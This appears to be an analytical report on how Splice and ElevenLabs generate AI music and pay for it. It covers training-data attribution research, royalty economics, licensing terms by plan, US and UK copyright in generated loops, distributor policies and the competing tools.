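The attribution methods that need the least computation compare sounds. An encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers, and software ranks the training recordings by how close their lists are to that of the generated track. This doesn't require access to the music model, but two guitarists can sound alike even if the model learned from only one of them. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, concluded that these methods show what the encoder represents, not how the training data influenced the generator.

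In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) tested how well such methods find a known source. They fine-tuned 648 copies of three open music models, each on one to six clips, and generated about 95,000 samples from them. For each sample, they used four encoders to search for the clips used for fine-tuning among 228,000 unrelated ten-second clips.

The best encoder put about 40 per cent of the original clips in its top ten, or 44 per cent after extra training for the task. Averaged over the four encoders, the figure was 47 per cent when the clips shared an instrument, 31 per cent when they shared a musician and only 10 per cent when they shared a genre. It also fell when Yu and Liu used six clips instead of three. Finding the original clips would be much harder for a commercial model trained on millions of recordings.

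Even a perfect result wouldn't have shown how to divide money. Yu and Liu knew which clips they had used for fine-tuning, but not how much each one contributed or what the models had already learned from other music.

Influence methods try to answer a more relevant question: would the model still have produced this output without this recording? In principle, the influence of recording i on output y is

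influenceᵢ = L(y, model trained without i) − L(y, full model)

where L measures how badly a model reconstructs a piece of audio. If leaving out a guitar recording makes the model worse at reconstructing the output, the recording probably helped to produce it. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model once for every recording, so researchers approximate it. Many methods compare gradients, which describe how each recording would change the model's parameters in training.

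Another approach is unlearning, which Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, applied to a model trained on 115,000 tracks. The researchers, at Sony AI, reversed the problem. They adjusted the model so that it became worse at reconstructing the generated track, while disturbing everything else as little as possible. Then they checked which training tracks it had also become worse at:

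scoreᵢ = L(i, model after unlearning y) − L(i, full model)

As a check, Choi and colleagues unlearned 40 training tracks one at a time. With the best settings, the unlearned track came out as the most affected, as it should. They then scored the training data for its influence on 16 generated tracks and compared the results with those of two sound-matching methods. The results disagreed, with correlations of only 0.46 and 0.32. Nobody knows which recordings influenced those 16 tracks, so the researchers couldn't tell which method was right.

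Scoring all the training tracks for one output took about five hours on eight H100 chips. Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the genAI blender* (2026) puts the cost at about $250, around 2,000 times the price of a Splice credit. A company could analyse a random selection of outputs and divide the whole pool accordingly, but analysing even 1,000 would cost $250,000. Complete Music Update also notes that the method scores individual tracks. Press reports of results like "30 per cent Beatles" went well beyond the research.

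Some of the same researchers have since improved the method. But *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) tests it on images, not music, and describes current approaches as too unreliable for real-world use.

In one of their examples, they removed a random 40 per cent of the training images and retrained the model, and it still generated strikingly similar pictures from the same random starting points. If music models behave this way, removing any one recording may barely change what a model generates, even though the model learned everything from the recordings as a whole. Two guitarists with nearly identical styles could each score close to zero because the model could still learn the style from the other's recordings.

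Conversely, a few recordings can score highly for almost every output. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, fine-tuned four music models on 30,000 ten-second segments and generated 480 outputs from each. They split each score into parts common to all outputs, common to a group of outputs and specific to one output. The part common to all outputs accounted for 1 to 65 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the model and the method.

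Han and colleagues compare that common part to a general payment for training, which would leave the specific part as the basis for a royalty on a particular loop. But the specific part depends on how the researchers group the outputs, so an artist's royalty could too. When they switched from grouping by genre to grouping by the scores themselves, about half of the 50 highest-scoring segments changed under three of the methods. The study covers only models that generate music token by token, which may not include ElevenLabs' models.

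### When is a flat fee better?

Inaccurate estimates don't rule out royalties, but they make them riskier for musicians. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, use a model from economics to work out when the risk is worth taking. Their recommended royalty rate is

rate = I / α, where I = Cov(â, a) / Var(â)

Here, a is a musician's true contribution, â is the estimate, and α measures how much she dislikes uncertain income. The value of I is 1 when the estimates track her contribution perfectly and 0 when they are useless, and the rate can't go below 0 or above 1. With α = 2, perfect estimates would justify paying her 50 per cent of the revenue attributed to her music. With α still at 2 but I at 0.1, the rate would fall to 5 per cent, and most of her pay would have to come from a fixed fee.

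To test the estimates, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, an older model from Stability AI, on the catalogues of 22 artists. They then retrained it 22 times, leaving out one artist each time, and measured the effect on 200 generated tracks. They compared the results with the estimates from two influence methods.

The estimates were precise enough to justify a royalty for at most one of the 22 artists. The two methods ranked artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000, so payments based on the raw scores would have been very different. In a second test, on written melodies and chords from 100 artists, no artist qualified for a royalty.

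These experiments were small, and commercial models might behave differently. The experiments also don't prove that flat fees are fair. In the same economic model, a company that cared only about profit would always choose a flat fee, however accurate the estimates were, because musicians who dislike risk want extra money to accept a royalty. Zhang and colleagues get a positive royalty rate only because they make matching pay to contribution a goal in itself.

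Attribution methods are not yet reliable enough to use for deciding who gets paid for a generated loop. A record of the sample the producer chose is much better evidence, which is a strong reason for Splice to build tools that create variations of a chosen sample and avoid tools that generate loops from text prompts.

### Consent, payment and transparency

A precise payment can still be unfair if the musician never agreed to the use. *Key Principles for Ethical AI Use in Music Creation*, the law firm Manatt's summary of an article by one of its partners, calls for consent, fair compensation and transparency. It treats approval by both recording artists and songwriters as non-negotiable. Splice's promise to train only on sounds it has the rights to use is a weaker standard, because it doesn't require the musician's approval.

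Artists' consent may also depend on how the AI is used. Manatt's *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* notes that an artist may welcome AI in some contexts and not in others.

Paying all artists equally isn't always fair or sensible. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single rate drives away the creators with the best alternatives, who tend to be the most distinctive. Splice's rule of one credit per sample is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for how hard a sound would be to replace.

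A collective fund would avoid the need for attribution. *Towards Responsible AI Music* (2025) describes a proposal for a British royalty fund, financed by fees on AI companies and managed by musicians' organisations. The fees would be based on the number of prompts and outputs in the UK, or set as a share of British subscription revenue. Splice could do something similar on a small scale by putting part of each credit spent on a text tool into a fund for all its sample creators. Somebody would still have to decide how to divide the money, and a fund wouldn't help musicians who don't want their work used for training at all. Some musicians already use software that adds inaudible noise to their recordings to make them useless for training.

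To be transparent, Splice would need to publish three figures that are not public: what a sample creator earns from a credit, what ElevenLabs receives, and how much of that reaches the owners of the training music.

### What ElevenLabs pays voice and music creators

ElevenLabs has more experience paying people for voices than for music. People upload a copy of their own voice and earn money when customers generate speech with it. By about May 2026 they had earned more than $22 million, twice the total six months earlier, according to ElevenLabs. More than 10,400 people were earning from their voices, an average of about $2,100 each since the scheme began.

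Earnings probably vary widely around the average. One audiobook producer makes a full-time living from his voice, and a voice actor has earned more from the scheme than from her previous five years of acting. ElevenLabs chose these examples and doesn't publish the median. The $11 million that ElevenLabs paid in the latest six months was roughly 5 per cent of its revenue in that period, if revenue grew steadily between the published figures. Much of that revenue came from products that don't use these voices, so the 5 per cent isn't a royalty rate.

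ElevenLabs' consent terms for voice owners are better than any Splice has published for sample creators. Voice owners choose a price tier and the permitted uses, and they can withdraw after a notice period of up to two years. But the scheme works because the customer picks a particular voice, just as a producer picks a sample in a variation tool, so it isn't a precedent for a tool that generates music from a text prompt, where the customer makes no such choice.

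ElevenLabs' music schemes mostly pay people other than the owners of the training music. On the marketplace it opened in March 2026, users sell licences to songs they have generated, and the company's *Music Marketplace* says they earn at least 25 per cent of the purchase price. If a buyer paid $20, the person who wrote the prompt would get at least $5, before any fees and taxes. The page doesn't mention the owners of the training music, who may or may not receive a share under their own agreements.

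ElevenMusic also pays people who release music there, based on their share of streams rather than any contribution to the model. To qualify, they need a paid subscription, 11,000 lifetime streams and 50 followers, according to the AI Musicpreneur.

### Does payment make up for lost work?

People who accept all three standards can still disagree about whether a payment is enough if generated sounds replace the ones musicians used to sell. In the email that Billboard obtained, Kobalt told its songwriters that ElevenLabs' model was "not meant to replace traditional uses" of their work. On this view, AI mostly serves people who would never have hired a musician or bought a licence.

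The voice business offers some support for that. The audiobook producer started using ElevenLabs because recording his daughter's novels would have cost more than $3,000 each, which they couldn't afford, so no narrator lost a job. Customers have found the voice actor through the marketplace and then booked her for studio sessions. *Towards Responsible AI Music* also cites research that earlier automation increased the number of musicians but changed how income was distributed among them.

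But ElevenLabs also advertises its products as replacements for artists' work. On the same page as those stories, it says game developers can cast characters "without booking a single studio session". *Sounds on ElevenMusic*, Mulliner's announcement of the company's free library of AI-made loops, says producers can explore it "without needing to buy sample packs". The same kind of people sell sample packs and supply Splice. The announcement doesn't mention any payment to musicians.

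A musician's decision to sign a licence doesn't show that the pay is fair either. Zhang and colleagues assume in their model that a musician signs if the deal leaves her better off than refusing, and that refusing leaves her worse off as other people license their music and the generated music improves. Suppose a guitarist earns $1,000 a year from loops, and generated loops will cut that to $600 whether or not she signs. It would make sense for her to accept a $50 licence, but she would still be $350 worse off than before.

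With a tool that generates loops from text, the artists who lose income may not be the ones who get paid. If a Splice subscriber with 100 credits spends 30 on generated loops, sample creators get 70 credited uses instead of 100. Any payment for training goes to ElevenLabs' licensors, such as songwriters and production libraries, who may never have sold a loop. Splice's sample creators could therefore earn less even if both companies honour every contract they have signed.

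With a variation tool, those 30 credits would still go to sample creators, though perhaps to different ones. Nobody has published data on how often producers use generated loops in place of recorded ones. Splice could find out by giving a new tool to a random half of its subscribers and comparing how many catalogue samples each half licensed.

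## What may a producer do with the output, and who owns it?

A licence is permission to use something. If the producer has a licence for a guitar loop from Splice or ElevenLabs, that company can't object when she releases it in a song. Copyright is a right she can enforce against everyone else, including a stranger who copies the loop from her song. She may have a licence to use generated audio without owning the copyright in it.

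ElevenLabs tells users that they keep all rights in what they generate "as between you and ElevenLabs". This means only that ElevenLabs won't claim a producer's loop for itself. The company can't give the producer a copyright that the law doesn't recognise.

### What Splice allows

Splice treats a variation like any other sample. It is royalty-free, and the licence for the source sample covers it. Splice also lets the producer sell the finished beat as non-exclusive, royalty-free music if the platform accepts it. She can open the track with the loop playing alone, but she shouldn't dedicate the track to the public domain, because she doesn't own the loop.

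The restrictions also apply to variations, so she can't put them in a sample pack. The ban on AI training covers more than training, because Splice forbids using its sounds as "source or training material". If she uploaded a Splice guitar loop to ElevenLabs as reference audio, she would probably break Splice's terms. She would probably break ElevenLabs' terms as well, since users promise they have the rights to whatever they upload.

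Splice's September 2025 terms predate Variations, so they don't settle who owns a Variation. A producer should assume that she doesn't own it, just as she doesn't own any other sound from the catalogue.

### What ElevenLabs allows

ElevenLabs' permissions depend on the user's plan. The table follows the company's music terms of 9 October 2026.

| Plan | Downloads | Release on streaming services | Film, TV, radio and larger games | Music libraries |
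|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No | No | No | No |
| Starter | Standard quality | No | No | No |
| Creator | Standard quality | Yes | No | No |
| Pro, Scale, Business | High quality, including WAV | Yes | No | No |
| Enterprise Music Lite | High quality, including WAV | Yes | No | By agreement |
| Enterprise Music | High quality, including WAV | Yes | Yes | By agreement |

Every plan allows other commercial uses, such as advertising and podcasts. A year ago, ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music v1 Terms* (2025) required at least the Scale plan for online advertising. Producers can now also use the output in games that have earned less than $500,000 since release, if the developer earned less than $1 million from games in its last financial year.

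ElevenLabs' free plan is confusing because it permits commercial use but not downloads. An older copy of the company's general terms, *Terms of Service (EEA)*, limits free users to non-commercial use. A producer who wants to release music should pay for a plan.

Because of the ban on radio, a producer on the Creator plan can put a song on Spotify but may breach her licence if a radio station plays it. ElevenLabs makes no exception for a song in which only the guitar loop is generated. It might never enforce the ban against such a song, but a label or television producer would probably want written clarification. Splice's licence covers radio, film and television at no extra cost.

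When a user moves to a more expensive plan, ElevenLabs applies the new plan's rights to everything already in the account. A producer could try out loops on Starter and upgrade to Creator before releasing a song that uses them. If she later downgrades, she keeps the rights she had when she made each loop.

These plans apply to ElevenCreative and the API. ElevenMusic, the consumer app, has a separate subscription, and its $9.99 Pro plan is not the Pro plan in the table. White writes that ElevenMusic users can download their tracks and "take them elsewhere", but doesn't say what commercial rights they have. ElevenLabs' *ElevenMusic, ElevenCreative Music, and ElevenAPI* describes tracks from the other two products as cleared for commercial use and doesn't mention ElevenMusic in that sentence. ElevenMusic users should check their commercial rights before releasing anything.

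ElevenLabs sets tighter limits on songs from its marketplace. Buyers can't put the songs or remixes of them on streaming services, or claim to own them. A producer could use a marketplace song in a YouTube video but couldn't build her next single on it.

### Why Splice would need its own terms

When ElevenLabs launched its music generator in August 2025, it did not let users create songs for commercial music libraries, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs launches Eleven Music, an AI music generator*. The launch terms also barred users from selling output on its own, including as "audio samples".

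The current music terms no longer ban standalone sales, but the library ban still applies unless ElevenLabs gives written permission. At launch, that ban covered only libraries with a commercial purpose. It now covers any collection that other people can download or use in their own work, even for free, which clearly includes sample packs.

Splice's catalogue is this kind of collection, so it couldn't add ElevenLabs' output under the standard terms. Splice could avoid the library ban by giving each generated loop to only one producer, but it might then need permission to resell the model. ElevenLabs doesn't let ordinary customers offer its music models through their own platforms, and the *ElevenAPI Terms* (2026) also forbid them to pass on API access. There is some room for a product that generates music itself and distributes only the results, but a tool that sends users' prompts straight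 to the model would be harder to fit into that exception.

Splice would also need film, television and radio rights, or its new loops would come with a narrower licence than its old ones. The two companies presumably dealt with all this in a signed agreement, which isn't public.

Under a standard condition, authorised resellers must prominently display ElevenLabs' name, for example as "powered by ElevenLabs", which could help outsiders spot the partnership's products. Synthtopia's description of Splice Create doesn't include the name. If Splice accepted the condition, this is a little more evidence that the program doesn't use ElevenLabs' models, but Splice could have negotiated an exemption.

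### Copyright in the United States

The U.S. Copyright Office holds that copyright protects only what a human created. In its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (January 2025), the office concluded that prompts alone don't give users of current tools enough control to make them authors of the output.

Writing more prompts doesn't solve the problem. In 2023 the office refused to register an image by Jason Allen, who had entered at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney and would not exclude the AI-generated material from his claim. He challenged the refusal in court. The office would probably raise the same objection to music made from an ElevenLabs composition plan, which lists sections and styles, because the model still determines the notes.

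People can still own what they add. The office accepts claims to human work that remains perceptible in the output, to creative changes, and to creative selection or arrangement of generated material. In January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image a person assembled from AI-generated parts using inpainting. The registration covers how he selected and arranged the parts, but not the parts themselves.

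In the main court decision, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in Washington held in March 2025 that the author of a copyrighted work must be human. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the sole author of a picture, so the court didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool. The Copyright Office's view of prompts is therefore influential but not binding on courts.

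Suppose the producer generates a guitar loop from a text prompt. She writes a melody, plays it on a keyboard, and arranges both parts into a three-minute track.

| Part of the track | Does she have US copyright? | What could a stranger do without her permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Generated guitar loop | Probably not | Copy the loop, if he can isolate it |
| Melody | Yes, if it is original | Use the same general style, but not the melody |
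| Recording of her performance | Yes | Imitate its sound, without the melody |
| Arrangement | Yes, if her choices are creative enough | Arrange the loop differently |

Her claim to the arrangement is the least certain. Deciding when the guitar drops out and how the sections build could be creative enough, but repeating one loop for three minutes probably isn't. When she registers the track, the office expects her to disclose the generated loop and exclude it from her claim, unless the loop is trivial.

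A producer would have a stronger claim to a guitar part if she played some of it herself. With inpainting, ElevenLabs' model can keep her recording unchanged and generate a continuation, and she would still own the part she played. Audio Reference helps her claim less, because the result may contain nothing recognisable of hers.

If the loop is a Splice variation, the sample creator may own part of it. The new version could still contain the creator's composition, which is protected if it was original enough. But if the model generated entirely new audio, the creator's copyright in the recording probably doesn't cover it, because US law permits sound-alikes. Splice's contract would then provide most of the protection, and it doesn't bind someone who has never used Splice.

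### British law is different

Under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a musical work generated by computer without a human author can have copyright for 50 years. The legal author is whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for creating it. That could be the producer who wrote the prompt or the company that built the model, and British courts have barely tested the question. If the legal author were ElevenLabs, its promise that users keep their rights would help the producer. It is also unclear how a work without a human author can meet the usual requirement of originality.

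The sound recording has separate protection. A recording doesn't have to be original in the same sense, as long as it wasn't copied from an earlier one, so a generated loop may well qualify. The producer could have rights in Britain that she lacks in the United States. Those rights may not last, because the British government consulted in 2024 on abolishing the rule for computer-generated works.

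### When two producers get similar loops

Generated output may not be unique. ElevenLabs warned at launch that its output might be similar or identical to what other users receive, and ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, recorded a similar warning in May 2026. Mulliner also explains that all sounds generated with ElevenMusic's Sounds feature join a public library. Another producer can then download the same loop. Variations are less likely to match another producer's sound than the original sample is, but two producers could still get similar results by starting from the same popular loop.

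Neither producer would necessarily infringe the other's rights, but an automated system such as YouTube's Content ID could still flag one of the songs, because it compares recordings without checking licences.

Splice offers certified licences for producers to use when YouTube, CD Baby or DistroKid flags a track. For a variation, it directs them to the licence for the original sample. This licence proves they had permission to use the original, but a reviewer might not hear the connection if the variation sounds very different. Producers would be sensible to save the project file and the plugin's record of the source as well.

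ElevenLabs makes users responsible for checking that output is safe to release. A producer should keep the prompt, the date and the original download for each loop. She can use them to show where the loop came from, but not to prove that it doesn't resemble someone else's song.

### What distributors and streaming services accept

Distributors can reject music that is legal. On 30 April 2026 Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore said they were automatically blocking tracks made "partly or fully" on unlicensed AI platforms. One guitar loop from such a platform could therefore get a song blocked. ElevenLabs has a licence from Believe, so its loops shouldn't trigger the ban.

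Believe's chief executive told Music Business Worldwide that the detection technology was "99% reliable" and could identify the model behind a track. He didn't say whether that meant it missed 1 per cent of AI tracks, wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human-made ones, or both. A short loop under drums and vocals is also likely to be harder to detect than a whole generated song. Believe hasn't said how it treats Splice's variations, and it didn't name the company they come from as either licensed or unlicensed.

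Believe's September deal with Suno doesn't cover tracks from Suno's older models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* (2026). A producer with a loop from one of those models in her project may therefore still have to replace it.

Other companies look at how much of the music a person made. *Statement on AI Music*, from the distributor Unchained Music, rejects tracks made substantially or entirely by AI without meaningful human involvement. It counts editing, arrangement and production as human input, so the producer's track should pass.

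Tidal stopped paying royalties for wholly AI-generated music on 15 July 2026. According to 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won't Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*, the rule applies only when generative AI made every component of a track. The producer's own melody should keep her track eligible. A song generated entirely with ElevenLabs could get past Believe's block and still earn no royalties on Tidal, even though the model was licensed.

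Wieduwilt (2026) reports in *Believe, TuneCore, and Spotify crack down on unlicensed AI music in 2026* that Spotify's verification badge, launched on the same day as Believe's ban, excludes profiles that mainly represent AI-generated artists. A musician who uses one generated loop should still be able to keep her badge, but she might lose it if she releases a catalogue of generated songs.

The producer may also have to disclose the loop when she uploads the track. ElevenLabs makes users responsible for following each platform's rules on labelling AI-generated content. Splice warns that most distributors want to know about any licensed third-party material, even if it is royalty-free. She may therefore have to tell the distributor both that a generated Splice loop is licensed and that AI made it.

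## Are Splice and ElevenLabs partners or competitors?

Splice and ElevenLabs are both partners and competitors. ElevenLabs supplies the models for Splice's promised tools, but it also gives away loops to the kind of people who pay Splice for them. According to Music Business Worldwide, it started on 13 August 2026, 86 days after the companies announced their deal, by opening a free library called Sounds on ElevenMusic.

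### How Sounds works

A producer who needs a bass line can sign in to ElevenMusic with a free account, listen to AI-made bass loops, drum loops and vocal chops (short slices of singing), and download the ones she likes. If nothing suits her track, she can describe the sound she wants, either a single instrument or several layered together, and ElevenLabs generates it. Mulliner writes that users get free generations every day but doesn't say how many.

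Everything users generate joins the public library, so ElevenLabs doesn't have to recruit sample creators. In 2024 Srivastava said Splice would not use AI to generate a library of samples, and ElevenLabs has now built such a library. That library could grow quickly. ElevenLabs' users generated nearly 14 million tracks in about seven months to March 2026. If they made sounds at the same rate, close to 2 million a month, the library would pass Splice's 3 million samples in less than two months.

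But many of those sounds might not be worth having. A producer who rejects four bass loops before getting a good one has added five to the library, unless ElevenLabs filters out the rejects, which Mulliner doesn't mention. On Splice, someone had to decide that each sound was good enough to sell.

The two libraries also differ in who gets paid. Splice pays a sample's creator when a subscriber spends a credit on it. ElevenLabs has not announced any payment to users when other people download their generated loops, though users can earn money from songs they publish on ElevenMusic or its marketplace. Free downloads produce no revenue to share, so the owners of the training music may also get little from Sounds, even if their licences entitle them to a share.

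Mulliner also argues that finding the right sound sometimes takes longer than making it. If producers come to agree, Splice has a problem, because much of what it sells is a good way to search. A hobbyist who needs a decent drum loop might cancel Splice and use Sounds. Someone who wants a particular guitarist's playing, or a clear licence for a commercial release, has more reason to stay. Neither company has published figures on how many people have switched.

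### What does an eight-second loop cost?

Sounds is free to producers, but generating music isn't free to ElevenLabs or its business customers. In November 2026, ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs* listed music generation at $0.15 per minute, the same price that The Decoder reported in May. At that rate, an eight-second loop costs

8/60 × $0.15 = $0.02

That is a fifth of the price of a Splice credit on the Creator plan (10 cents) and less than a sixth of the price on the Sounds plan (13 cents).

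This comparison favors ElevenLabs because it assumes the first attempt is good enough. A producer who needs five attempts spends 10 cents. ElevenLabs' method for making a seamless eight-second loop also involves generating 13 seconds of new audio, which costs about 3 cents, or more if the company charges for the audio it copies. Somebody then has to find the beat and trim the file.

The two prices also cover different things. A developer pays two cents for raw audio, while a credit has to cover Splice's search tools, the licence, the payment to the sample creator and Splice's margin.

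A producer who wants to release music made with ElevenLabs on streaming services needs at least its Creator plan, at $22 a month. That includes 147 minutes of music, enough for about 1,100 eight-second loops. Splice's plan of the same name gives her about 200 downloads for $19.99. If she uses only 20 loops a month, though, each costs about a dollar from either company. For WAV files, she would need ElevenLabs' Pro plan, at $99 a month.

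The list price would be a bigger problem for Splice itself. Variations generates five versions at a time, and in Splice's example each lasts 16 seconds. At the list price, Splice would pay ElevenLabs 20 cents for those 80 seconds. A subscriber who keeps one version pays 10 or 13 cents, part of which goes to the sample creator, and a subscriber who keeps none pays nothing. Splice would need a large discount, shorter previews or a limit on how often people can generate. ElevenLabs negotiates terms with large customers, so a discount is likely.

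### Why would Splice buy from a competitor?

Neither chief executive explained why Splice should buy a model when it could build one, so the arguments on both sides are inferences from public information about the companies.

Money is an obvious reason for Splice not to build its own music model. Forbes estimates that ElevenLabs made $116 million in profit in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs’s $11B valuation is more than twice the size of Suno’s*. That is roughly as much as Splice's reported revenue. ElevenLabs can also spread the cost of a model across its own apps and every company that uses its API, while Splice would have to recover it from its sample subscribers.

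Splice may also have wanted to move faster. ElevenLabs made six additions to ElevenMusic between 18 June and 25 August and released two new music models between May and September. Meanwhile, Splice apparently missed its summer date for Magic Fit. With an outside model, Splice's researchers could spend more time on problems specific to producers, such as fitting a loop to the chords of an existing track.

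Quality is a weaker argument for the partnership, because ElevenLabs ranks near the middle of Artificial Analysis' listening tests, well behind Suno for songs with vocals. But in May 2026 Suno still used the models that the major labels had sued over, and Splice would have struggled to build on those while promising artists fair compensation. ElevenLabs' licences probably mattered more to Splice than a higher ranking.

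### The risks for Splice

If one of Splice's new tools became popular, ElevenLabs could add something similar to ElevenMusic, an app White describes as designed for "musicians, hobbyists, and anyone with a song idea". ElevenLabs could charge less than Splice because it wouldn't have to pay a sample creator for each loop. ElevenMusic's Pro plan already costs $9.99 a month, $3 less than Splice's Sounds plan. Depending on the contract, ElevenLabs might also be able to study Splice's requests to learn what producers want.

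ElevenLabs also decides when to retire its models and what to charge for them. It is about to retire Music v1, so Splice would have to move any tool it had built on v1 to a newer model. The same request might then produce a noticeably different loop. ElevenLabs cut its self-serve API price for music by up to 50 per cent, according to The AI Musicpreneur, when it launched v2 a week after the Splice deal. Nothing public suggests that Splice has a guarantee against later price increases.

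Splice can limit these risks if it keeps control of the catalogue, the plugin and the licence, and treats the model as replaceable. It already has its own model for Variations. Stability AI's Stable Audio 3.0 family also includes open-weight models, which other companies can download and run on their own computers. A supplier can't switch off a model that Splice runs itself, but Splice would have to pay for the chips and the engineers.

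Adobe already mixes suppliers this way. In Firefly, its AI app for making images, video and audio, users can generate speech with either Adobe's model or ElevenLabs'. For music, though, Adobe uses its own model.

ElevenLabs has much less to lose than Splice. Its growth comes mainly from voice agents, so losing Splice as a customer would probably make little difference to its finances. Splice is more useful to ElevenLabs as a way, though not the only way, to reach working producers.

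### ElevenLabs' deals with FL Studio and Universal

Five months before the Splice deal, ElevenLabs announced a similar partnership with FL Studio, a DAW made by the Belgian company Image-Line. ElevenLabs says more than 100 million producers have used FL Studio over the past 20 years. Image-Line also sells FL Cloud, a subscription that includes samples, so ElevenLabs was already working with one of Splice's competitors.

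The partnership's first product was a modest trial offer that gave FL Cloud Pro subscribers three free months of ElevenLabs' Creator plan, worth $66. Wieduwilt's *FL Studio gives 100 million users a free AI sample generator* dates the announcement to 9 December 2025, but its headline overstates the offer, which was temporary and limited to existing subscribers. Beyond the trial, ElevenLabs said only that the companies would "explore" new tools.

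Image-Line has since released FL Studio 2026. Its AI assistant, Gopher, can change a track's volume or rearrange the mixer on request, and its Loop Starter feature helps users begin a track with sounds from FL Cloud. MusicRadar's *You can now control FL Studio with an agentic AI chatbot* describes both without mentioning ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs may be involved in something less visible, but this is a reason not to expect too much from the Splice announcement, which was just as vague about products.

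The agreement with Universal, announced on 10 September 2026, is more ambitious. ElevenLabs calls it a multi-year licensing deal, its first with a major label. It starts with a platform where fans will be able to make remixes, mashups and new interpretations of songs by participating artists. It will also offer "personalized vocal experiences". ElevenLabs doesn't explain the phrase, but it might mean hearing a song in a different voice. The platform was still in development when the companies announced it.

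ElevenLabs will keep the platform separate from ElevenMusic and from the API it sells to other businesses. Using ElevenLabs' models therefore probably won't, on its own, allow Splice to offer loops based on Universal's recordings.

The agreement does overlap with Splice's plans in another way. ElevenLabs and Universal will also develop AI audio products for artists and songwriters, and Splice had agreed nine months earlier to explore tools for artists with Universal. Universal could have the two companies work on different tools or decide it needs only one of the companies. It also has other options, since it has licensed music to Udio and joined Sony and Warner in investing in Stability AI.

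### Splice's connections to other software

Splice can reach producers without ElevenLabs. Its catalogue is built into several DAWs, and it now has its own DAW, Splice Create.

In April 2026, a month before the ElevenLabs deal, Splice released its connector for Claude, according to We Rave You's *Splice Sounds is now available inside Claude via MCP* (2026). The connector also works with the code editors Cursor, Windsurf and VS Code. A producer can type "dark lo-fi guitar loop around 80 BPM", an example from Splice, and get matching recordings from the catalogue. She can then ask for drums, bass and keys to go with one. Anyone with a free account can search and build these stacks of loops, but downloading samples requires a subscription and credits.

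This is nearly as convenient as a text-to-music generator, and Splice still knows whom to pay. But the producer can only get sounds somebody has already made. A generative tool would be most useful when the search finds something close but not quite right.

### Suno, Google, Stability AI and Adobe

Splice and ElevenLabs also share competitors, such as Suno. Suno released version 2.0 of its browser-based DAW, Suno Studio, on the same day ElevenLabs opened Sounds. Suno is best known for finished songs, but Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches Studio 2.0 with MIDI support, an AI chat bar* places Studio at "the professional end of music-making". Suno does not limit downloads from Studio, although it plans to cap how many songs its users can download elsewhere.

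Studio gives producers far more control than Sounds does, and it could replace a sample library for some of them. A producer can generate a song, split it into stems and keep only the guitar. She can also import her own drums, add effects and automate changes such as a gradual fade. If she can't find the effect she wants, she can describe it in the chat bar and have Studio build it as a plugin, according to Suno's *Introducing Studio 2.0*.

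It is less clear what artists get. Suno's agreements include revenue sharing with rightsholders, according to Axios. Warner's chief executive said the label's artists and songwriters would share in the money from Suno's more than 2 million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). But The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* concluded that labels would be paid from launch and artists only once a later product came out.

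Suno plans to later offer opt-in "experiences" built around individual artists, who would be paid for taking part, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*. Warner could still pass some of its current Suno revenue on to artists before then. None of these reports describes a payment to an individual musician when a producer keeps a particular guitar part.

Stability AI's plugin competes more directly with Splice's. It generates audio on a track inside Logic or Ableton Live, at the project's tempo, and saves several takes for the producer to compare. It runs only on Macs for now. Stability AI calls its models "commercially safe" and says users own what they make, but in its post about the plugin, it doesn't say whose music the models were trained on or whether those people get paid.

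Google's and Adobe's tools are less relevant to someone looking for a loop. On 24 July Google added song generation to Spaces, part of its Flow Music platform, along with tools to replace sections and extend tracks. Adobe designed Firefly's music generator for video makers, and it matches a track to a clip's length and mood. It might take some work from producers who write background music, but it isn't much use for making a beat.

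The table compares these tools with Splice's existing Variations feature because Splice and ElevenLabs haven't shown a joint product. "Not stated" means that the information isn't in the announcement or news report about the tool, though the company may have published it elsewhere.

| Tool | Where the sound comes from | What the producer controls | Whose music trained the model? | Who gets paid for a sound she keeps? |
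|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice Variations | A sample she picks | Key, tempo, scale and favoured notes | Licensed recordings, owners not named | The creator of the sample |
| Sounds on ElevenMusic | Her prompt, or other users' prompts | The description | Licensed music, including from Merlin and Kobalt, according to ElevenLabs | Nobody, as far as ElevenLabs has announced |
| Suno Studio | A generated song or her own audio | Stems, MIDI, effects and automation | Warner and Suno's users, with BMG and Believe being added | Rightsholders, through a share of revenue |
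| Google Flow Music | A generated song | Sections and length | Not stated | Not stated |
| Stable Audio plugin | A generated track | Tempo, length and choice of takes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Adobe Firefly | A generated soundtrack | Length and mood | Not stated | Not stated |

A Splice tool built on ElevenLabs' models would compete with all of these, including ElevenLabs' own. The model wouldn't give Splice much of an advantage, because other developers can use ElevenLabs' music models for 15 cents a minute. Splice would have to stand out through its catalogue, its licence and how well the tool fits into a producer's project. Paying sample creators could also help, if enough subscribers care about it to spend a credit on a loop when a similar one is free.
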